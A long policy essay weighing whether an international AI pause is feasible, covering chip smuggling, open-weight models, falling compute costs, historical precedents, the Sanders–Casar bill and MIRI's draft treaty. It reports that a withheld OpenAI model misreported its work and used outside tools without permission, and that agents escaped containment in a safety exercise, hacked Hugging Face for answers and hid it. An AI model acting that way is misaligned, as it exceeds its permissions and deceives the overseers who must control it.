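On 3 December 2026 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, testified to the Senate Banking Committee about exports to China. "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he said (quoted in Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He had never acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He denied that Nvidia had knowingly diverted chips or broken export controls. Nvidia is investigating Megaspeed, a customer based in Singapore, but has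 not found proof that it smuggled anything, according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). The Justice Department is also investigating.

Huang's admission is good evidence that smuggling happens, because he had strong reasons to deny it, but it doesn't establish how many chips have been smuggled. Barnett writes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips. Ten thousand H100s would be less than 1 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, so controls could catch nearly all of the world's chips and still miss enough for a serious training run. But a smuggler would still have to gather them in one place, unless distributed training improves enough to make that unnecessary.

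Outsiders would struggle to notice a gap of that size in the accounts. Epoch AI estimates chip sales from company reports and analysts' figures, and its ranges typically run from about two-thirds to one and a half times the central estimate. A treaty would need the manufacturers' own records of each chip. Even those could be incomplete, as nuclear inspectors found in Iraq.

Developers can get around export controls by using chips remotely as well as by smuggling them. Senator Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, said that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand over the internet, which he treats as a loophole (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). But Barnett wants governments to encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of buying chips, because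 a rented chip stays in a large data centre that inspectors know about. Both positions make sense, because export controls try to keep chips from one country, while a pause would require knowing what every large group of chips is doing.

Tracking new chips is easier than finding old ones, and growing sales would make the old ones a smaller share of the total. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5 times a year. If that continued, the world's stock of AI computing power would grow about sixfold in two years, and chips sold before tracking began would make up only 16 per cent of it. However, Barnett warns that states expecting a ban might stockpile untracked chips first.

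### Open-weight models a few months behind

Developers of open-weight models publish the trained models, so anyone can download, run and modify them. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, the best of these models were on average four months behind the leading closed models between January and May 2026. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the gap on 3 December at 93 days for the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, and 177 days for Amazon's Ergo. British government testers found a gap of four to seven months in hacking skills, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

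Catching up also takes less compute than leading. In Epoch AI's data, OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released less than six months later, scores 148 with roughly a tenth of the estimated training compute. Epoch AI marks its compute estimate for GPT-5 as speculative, so the true ratio could be quite different.

Governments cannot recall a model once its developer has published it. A model is made up of numbers called weights, and those of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. A model that took 100,000 chips to train can run on a few. Barnett thinks governments must stop a dangerous model before anyone trains it, because no one knows how to prove to a rival that every copy is gone.

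Open weights are a smaller obstacle to a pause than they may appear. A pause could leave existing models in use, so nobody would need to recall them. Developers of the next open models would also need large numbers of chips, and a limit on training would apply to Kimi's developer and Amazon as much as to OpenAI. Open models trail closed ones by a few months, which matters most if governments act late. If a company trained a dangerous closed model and governments did not restrain other developers, an equivalent might be free to download within half a year.

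### How quickly a compute limit goes out of date

If the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of r each year and chip prices stay the same, matching a training run that costs C today will cost C/rᵗ after t years. With r = 3, matching a $100 million run would cost $100 million/3⁴, or about $1.2 million, after four years.

Threefold a year is near the low end of recent estimates. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) combines several that are close to it. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), probably the best measurement so far, compares models' abilities with their training compute and release dates. At constant compute, a model's score rose by about 0.297 points a year. Multiplying compute by e, about 2.7, added 0.168 points. A year of better methods therefore raised scores as much as multiplying compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or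 about 6. At that rate, after four years the $100 million run would cost about $77,000, and a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need 77.

Other researchers think progress is faster still. Anson Ho of Epoch AI's best guess is 10 times a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 50. The highest estimate is Aaron Scher's, in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The last column of this table shows how long it would be before a developer could match the ability of today's $100 million run under a legal limit of a hundredth of that run's training compute.

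| Yearly fall in compute needed | Cost after four years | Years until the run fits under the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | $6.3 million | 6.6 |
| 3 times | $1.2 million | 4.2 |
| 6 times | $77,000 | 2.6 |
| 10 times | $10,000 | 2.0 |
| 60 times | $8 | 1.1 |

The last row is hard to believe, which suggests that the fastest rates come from short bursts of catching up that could not continue for four years. Cheaper chips would cut the other costs by another factor of five over four years if performance per dollar kept rising by 49 per cent a year, as it has since 2023.

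A limit on compute would therefore need regular tightening. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that, at threefold yearly progress, a training run that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 needed only about 1,000 two years later. Inspectors would have to watch smaller and smaller groups of chips, and Barnett thinks the approach would fail if one consumer graphics card were enough to train a dangerous model. The American ban on supersonic flight over land never needed such tightening, because better engineering does not change the speed of sound.

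A fixed limit on training compute would slow progress even if nobody tightened it. The compute used for frontier training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and methods improve sixfold a year, so effective compute grows about 30-fold a year. A limit would stop the growth in compute but not the improvement in methods. Measured in doublings, it would remove a little under half of the yearly growth.

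A limit on compute might remove more than half of AI progress, because better methods seem to depend partly on growing compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient in a small training run and 26 times as efficient in one with 30 times as much compute. Two changes of this kind could account for most of the measured progress between 2017 and 2023. In that case, developers who could not train larger models would lose some of the benefit of new methods. But these experiments were tiny, and applying the results to real models means extrapolating to about 100,000 times as much compute.

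Ho thinks much of the remaining progress came from better data, including data that larger models generate. Distillation lets a follower copy an ability cheaply once somebody has paid for the first model, so part of the measured fall in cost reflects imitation. If a pause kept anyone from training a more capable model, followers would have nothing better to copy. The table may therefore be a fair guide to how soon many people could repeat today's best results, but make surpassing them look closer than it is.

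### Uranium, fertility clinics and aircraft makers

Enriching uranium for a bomb, like training an AI model, takes rare equipment and a great deal of energy. But enrichment became easier to hide. The first large American plants pumped uranium gas through miles of porous barriers. Later plants used centrifuges, which need roughly a fiftieth of the electricity and can fit into a much smaller building. Iran put one such plant inside a mountain. Centrifuge designs leaked in the 1970s, when the engineer A. Q. Khan took plans from the Netherlands to Pakistan.

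Even so, only nine states have the bomb, partly for a physical reason. Better centrifuges make enrichment plants smaller but don't reduce the amount of uranium a bomb needs, so inspectors can still track it by the kilogram. Nobody knows of a similar minimum for the compute needed to build a dangerous AI system. Thieves can also copy a model without removing the original, which is impossible with uranium. The nuclear precedent supports Miotti as long as training needs a large industrial site, but much less after that.

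Many of the tools for cloning were already widespread in private fertility clinics, but hardly anyone wanted a cloned child. Governments could easily have controlled the few makers of supersonic airliners, but airlines didn't want the aircraft either.

Nuclear reactors needed specialised manufacturers and enriched fuel, both of which are scarce. This gave suppliers some influence over who could build reactors, but it did not force countries that wanted them to go without, and only some countries gave them up.

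We can sort the cases by how easy the inputs were to get and how much people wanted the result. Recreational drugs, which are on Katja Grace's list of restrained technologies, are a case where the inputs were easy to get and many people wanted the result.

| | Weak demand | Strong demand |
|---|---|---|
| **Widespread inputs** | Human cloning: no credible case | Recreational drugs: a large illegal trade despite bans |
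| **Scarce inputs** | Supersonic airliners: none in service since 2003 | Nuclear weapons: nine states. Reactors: some countries stopped and others did not |

The table has only one or two cases in each cell, so it can only suggest a pattern. Restraint held where demand was weak, whether or not the inputs were scarce. Where demand was strong, scarcity seems to have limited violations to a few holdouts, while widely available inputs allowed a large illegal trade. CFCs also fit this pattern, because there were few producers and the phase-out succeeded once substitutes had reduced demand.

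Widespread inputs alone do not make restraint impossible, so critics who point only to smuggled chips or downloadable models have not made their case. They must also show strong demand, which AI has. In 2026 AI is closest to nuclear weapons in this table, with strong demand and a few scarce inputs that governments could control if they agreed to. Falling compute needs are making it more like drugs, whose inputs are widespread, and every year of unrestricted research and untracked chip sales speeds that up.

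## What kind of AI pause could these cases support?

Governments could control AI's few scarce inputs if they agreed to, but there are other proposals for holding AI back. Companies could restrain themselves, one country could pass a law, or towns could refuse to host data centres. All of these approaches have precedents among the earlier cases, some much more encouraging than others.

### OpenAI withholds a model

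In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, that the model could finish harder tasks without help than earlier ones, but was less honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also more likely to push ahead without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when that might be unsafe.

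Zeff calls this a rare case of a major developer abandoning a release over safety. But an assistant that misreports its own work is also a poor product, so OpenAI gave up less than it might seem. It kept developing more capable models and released one of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI withheld a product for a few weeks, whereas campaigners for a pause want companies to stop developing more capable systems.

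### Why rival companies cannot copy Asilomar

Some company leaders say they would slow down if others did. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a press release from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were pausing too. A month later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, strongly backed an attempt to slow down, provided other countries joined.

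On 12 September Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the four companies in a federal court in California. They argue that the leaders made an illegal agreement between competitors, which would make the subscriptions worth less (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The court will have to decide whether public statements of support amount to an agreement. Amodei had anticipated the problem, and wrote that the American government should mediate such talks "or at least enable" them.

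The plaintiffs object to rivals agreeing among themselves to slow down, which is roughly what biologists did before the Asilomar meeting of 1975. They do not object to a company slowing down on its own or to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026).

A handful of companies build frontier AI, and four of their leaders took one day to agree in public, so the number of people involved is not the obstacle. But the biologists had no products to protect and little to gain from a forbidden experiment they could not publish. An AI company can profit from an unreleased model by using it for its own research, where rivals would not see it. The biologists also soon had a common funder that could withdraw grants from anyone who broke the rules. Without something similar, each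 AI company would have to trust its competitors, and a court might punish them all for coordinating. The companies' goodwill is more useful if it leads them to support a law, as DuPont eventually supported limits on CFCs.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced such a law in September 2026. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), companies would then have to submit plans before developing a model and get approval before releasing it to the public.

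The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence in two ways. The first definition covers any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This is broader than the usual meaning, since most writers use the word for AI far more capable than people, and the bill would also cover a system that was only as good as people. The second definition covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the American government. Offenders could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

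The bill also bans systems with any of six "precursor" traits, and these have drawn the sharpest criticism. In the magazine Reason, Del Schlangen points out that one trait is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research, and another is the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. The sponsors said in a press release that today's models can do both. Since the bill forbids possessing or funding such a system as well as developing one, Schlangen concludes that it would outlaw AI that leading companies already have.

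Casar has said the bill would not pause all AI. But judging by the wording Schlangen quotes, the objection is sound, and the bill would go well beyond a pause that leaves existing systems in use.

The national laws that lasted were easier to apply than the bill would be. Britain's ban on implanting cloned embryos and the FAA's speed limit both prohibit an act that anyone can recognise. The bill bans a capacity, which officials would have to test for, and companies and officials could disagree about the result. The FAA chose to limit speed rather than noise for much the same reason.

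The psychologist Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, raises a different objection in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026). He accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years, but thinks a permanent ban in the United States alone would guarantee that the country fell behind. A speed limit over America protected Americans from sonic booms whatever other countries did, but an American ban on superintelligence would not protect them from a Chinese superintelligence, and Chinese developers are only months behind.

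A national law could still lead to an international one. American CFC producers came to support the Montreal Protocol partly because they feared being restricted alone, and AI companies facing a strict American law might likewise come to support a treaty with China.

Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill has little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress, though several employees of leading AI companies endorsed it. Casar has since proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement (AI that designs and builds better AI), and he thinks some Republicans might support it. Schlangen notes that the full bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it, so a narrower bill would have to define it first.

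### A treaty assembled from arms control

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft agreement in November 2025 that avoids much of this trouble by limiting a quantity. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the United States and China would sign first and other countries would join later. Developers would have to report any training run above 10²² floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that chips perform, and could not exceed 10²⁴. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, starting with GPT-4 in 2023, so the ceiling is less than a tenth of what GPT-4 used.

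Owners of more than 16 H100 chips, or the equivalent, would have to move them into monitored buildings. Sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second at full speed, so they would need about a week to reach the reporting level and two years to reach the prohibited one. Cheating with a small, unmonitored cluster would therefore be very slow, at least until training methods improved.

Most of the fifteen articles copy an older rule.

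| Article | What it requires | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| I | Members must not build superintelligence or let others build it on their territory | Non-Proliferation Treaty |
| V | Members gather AI chips in monitored buildings | START I, the 1991 American–Soviet treaty on long-range nuclear weapons |
| VII | Members prove that nobody is using the chips for banned training | START I's sharing of missile test data, and cameras at nuclear plants |
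| VIII | Members restrict research that would make powerful AI easier to build | America's 1946 Atomic Energy Act |
| X | Members can request inspections at short notice | Chemical Weapons Convention |
| XII | Members may use sanctions and, as a last resort, force | The UN Charter |

START I is probably a better model for an AI pause than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let the strongest powers keep their weapons. Under START I, the two leading rivals limited themselves to 6,000 deployed warheads each. But they were capping weapons they already had in enormous numbers, and neither had to give up the chance to develop a new one.

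MIRI's precedents for the research restrictions are American domestic rules. The best known treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it. A government can impose such a rule on its own scientists, but the Soviet germ laboratories showed that making a rival's scientists obey is a different problem.

MIRI's draft may also repeat a weakness of the Biological Weapons Convention, under which an accused country may hold a veto. Short-notice inspections would need unanimous approval from an Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, so either could apparently block an inspection of itself. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, required only a majority vote of a 15-member council. That would catch more cheating, but the two countries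 that matter most would be less likely to sign. The later draft partly makes up for the veto by committing both countries to monitor each other with their intelligence services.

A member could leave on 12 months' notice, compared with three months under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. During that year the other members could act to ensure that the departing country did not keep the means to build superintelligence, and it would have to cooperate. A country leaving in order to build superintelligence would have little reason to cooperate.

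MIRI does not expect governments to adopt all this at once. It imagines the United States and China first promising not to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, then notifying each other of large training runs, and only later negotiating limits. It also notes that political will often seems absent until a crisis suddenly produces it. The Montreal Protocol followed roughly that path, beginning modestly soon after the discovery of the ozone hole.

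### Votes against data centres

American voters have already acted locally, siding against data centres in nearly every local ballot measure on the subject on 3 November 2026. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* cites CNBC's count of 41 measures in ten states. Capital B reported that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota, and that opponents complained about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

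Local opposition also stopped some reactors, beginning with Bodega Bay in California. People living near a proposed reactor feared an accident, the same danger that safety rules addressed, so protest and regulation reinforced each other. A data-centre company, by contrast, could satisfy its neighbours by paying for its own power and using less water, without making its AI any safer. It can also build elsewhere, because its customers need not live nearby. Delays cost less too, because a data centre takes far less time to build than most reactors did.

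Without a national law, local votes are therefore more likely to move data centres elsewhere than to stop AI. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed such a law in March 2026. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would halt construction of new data centres nationwide until Congress passed a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. Such a bill might attract unusual allies, since Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, both oppose data centres.

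### Could a pause last too long?

Advocates of a pause usually worry that it would fail. Matthew Barnett worried about the opposite in *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (2023), which he wrote before co-founding Mechanize. He put the chance at between 10 and 50 per cent that legal restrictions would delay advanced AI by more than ten years, with no predictable end. He described three ways this could happen:

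- Governments could ban AI outright from fear, as many have banned human cloning.
- They could extend a temporary pause. In 2011 Germany suspended some nuclear power for three months after the Fukushima accident, and then decided to close every reactor.
- They could tighten the rules until nobody could afford to comply, as happened to some extent with American reactors.

He thought extension was the most likely outcome for an AI pause, because nobody knows how to prove that a system is not hiding its intentions. Companies would also keep accumulating chips during the pause, so lifting it could cause a sudden jump in AI ability, and governments would become more reluctant to lift it the longer it lasted.

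His examples are weaker than they look. Human cloning hasn't happened partly because few people wanted it, and the United States never banned it. An earlier German government had already planned a slow phase-out of nuclear power, so the three-month suspension revived an old policy. He also cites the 1958 moratorium on nuclear tests, which he says governments later wrote into a treaty. But the moratorium collapsed in 1961, when the Soviet Union resumed testing and set off the largest bomb ever built, and governments had to negotiate again to reach the 1963 treaty.

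The Non-Proliferation Treaty would have served him better. It began in 1970 with a 25-year term, and in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely.

Barnett also argued that a long pause would need a worldwide police state. He pointed out that countries cannot even get rid of tax havens, and that the rewards for breaking a pause would be far greater. Training also keeps getting cheaper. Based on the human brain's computing power, he estimated that developers might eventually train a human-level system with about 10²⁴ FLOP, which cost about $1 million in 2023. MIRI's ceiling is also 10²⁴ FLOP, so if he is right, the ceiling would have to come down and inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller groups of chips.

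A commenter replied that governments would sooner abandon a pause than accept totalitarian rule to preserve it. That seems right for most democracies, and it means a pause is more likely to fail than to lead to tyranny. Barnett answered that about a quarter of the world's people already live in closed autocracies.

He also thought in 2023 that the case for catastrophe had no firm evidence from real AI systems. There is more evidence now. By September 2026, according to Axios, more than a thousand OpenAI agents had escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the AI company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide what they were doing. This weakens his reason for optimism, which was that the models of the time behaved well, though it does not show that AI will kill everyone.

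### Heninger's boring future

Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts replied to Barnett and others a month later. He imagined telling someone in 1978 that no reactor begun after that year would open in the United States until 2023. That person might have expected a nuclear war or an Orwellian state to be the cause. In fact, an ordinary agency tightened its rules while the rest of the economy carried on. He thinks existing institutions could slow AI for decades in the same undramatic way.

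He also argues that preventing an invention is easier than stopping its spread. Innovation in any industry tends to depend on one or a few cities, and when regulation breaks up such a centre, the work seldom just moves abroad. Copying is easier than inventing because the designs already exist and everyone can see the benefit. By his count, about ten countries have nuclear weapons, but only the United States and France developed them independently.

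The second half of this argument fits AI well, because developers of open-weight models catch up with the leaders quickly and cheaply. A pause would therefore have to begin before anyone trains a dangerous model.

The first half is less certain. The leading work on cloning monkeys moved from Oregon to Shanghai, and much of the world's reactor construction moved to China. The United States and China both already have strong AI centres, so regulation in one country would not stop work in the other. Heninger expects training methods to improve much more slowly during a long pause, as money and talent go elsewhere, but that would also require both countries to stop.

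Heninger and Barnett disagree less than they seem to. Heninger reports that Barnett accepts that ordinary regulation might hold AI back for 50 years, and thinks only something like a 1,000-year pause would need more drastic measures. Heninger doubts that even a police state would last 1,000 years, because any institution has to persuade each new generation to keep it.

They still disagree about how much harm a long pause would do. Heninger quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who gives AI about a 20 per cent chance of destroying the world but thinks that without AI there is at least an even chance of catastrophe or severe decline within a century. Alexander therefore favours short, carefully designed pauses. Heninger regards the other dangers as real but much smaller, and expects progress to continue in fields such as fusion and space travel.

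### How a pause would end

Whether a pause becomes indefinite depends partly on what its authors write down at the start.

| Restraint or proposal | What would end it |
|---|---|
| 1974 letter on gene splicing | A better understanding of the hazards, or a way to contain them, with a meeting planned for the next year |
| California's 1976 moratorium on reactor sites | A federal solution to nuclear waste |
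| Data-centre bill | A law protecting the public from AI |
| Sanders–Casar pause | Safety rules from a new department |
| Sanders–Casar ban on superintelligence | Another act of Congress |
| MIRI's draft | A unanimous decision by the Executive Council |

The biologists could meet one of their conditions themselves, by building weaker bacteria. Californian electricity companies had to wait for the federal government to solve the waste problem, and fifty years later the United States still has no permanent disposal site for spent reactor fuel. So a pause on AI is more likely to end if the companies that want it lifted can meet its conditions themselves.

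The Sanders–Casar pause would end once officials finished their rules, which they could do without anyone having made AI safer. Marcus prefers Anthony Aguirre's condition, under which developers could build more capable systems only after showing a competent independent authority "with high assurance" that they could align and control them. This would give companies a reason to pay for safety research, and the law would not need to be repealed once they succeeded.

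Barnett's objection applies fully to this condition, since he doubted that anyone could meet such a standard within decades. But people who think the danger is large will see the inability to tell whether a system is safe as a reason to keep waiting. The objection counts against the pause only for someone who, like Barnett, expects AI to turn out reasonably well anyway. One commenter on his essay thought that even a 20 per cent chance of becoming fairly confident about safety would justify decades of delay.

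Legislators could also make a pause lapse unless they voted to renew it, as Congress does with its yearly block on trials of embryo editing. A clause like that would not have reassured Barnett much, but supporters of the pause would have to win the vote again every year.
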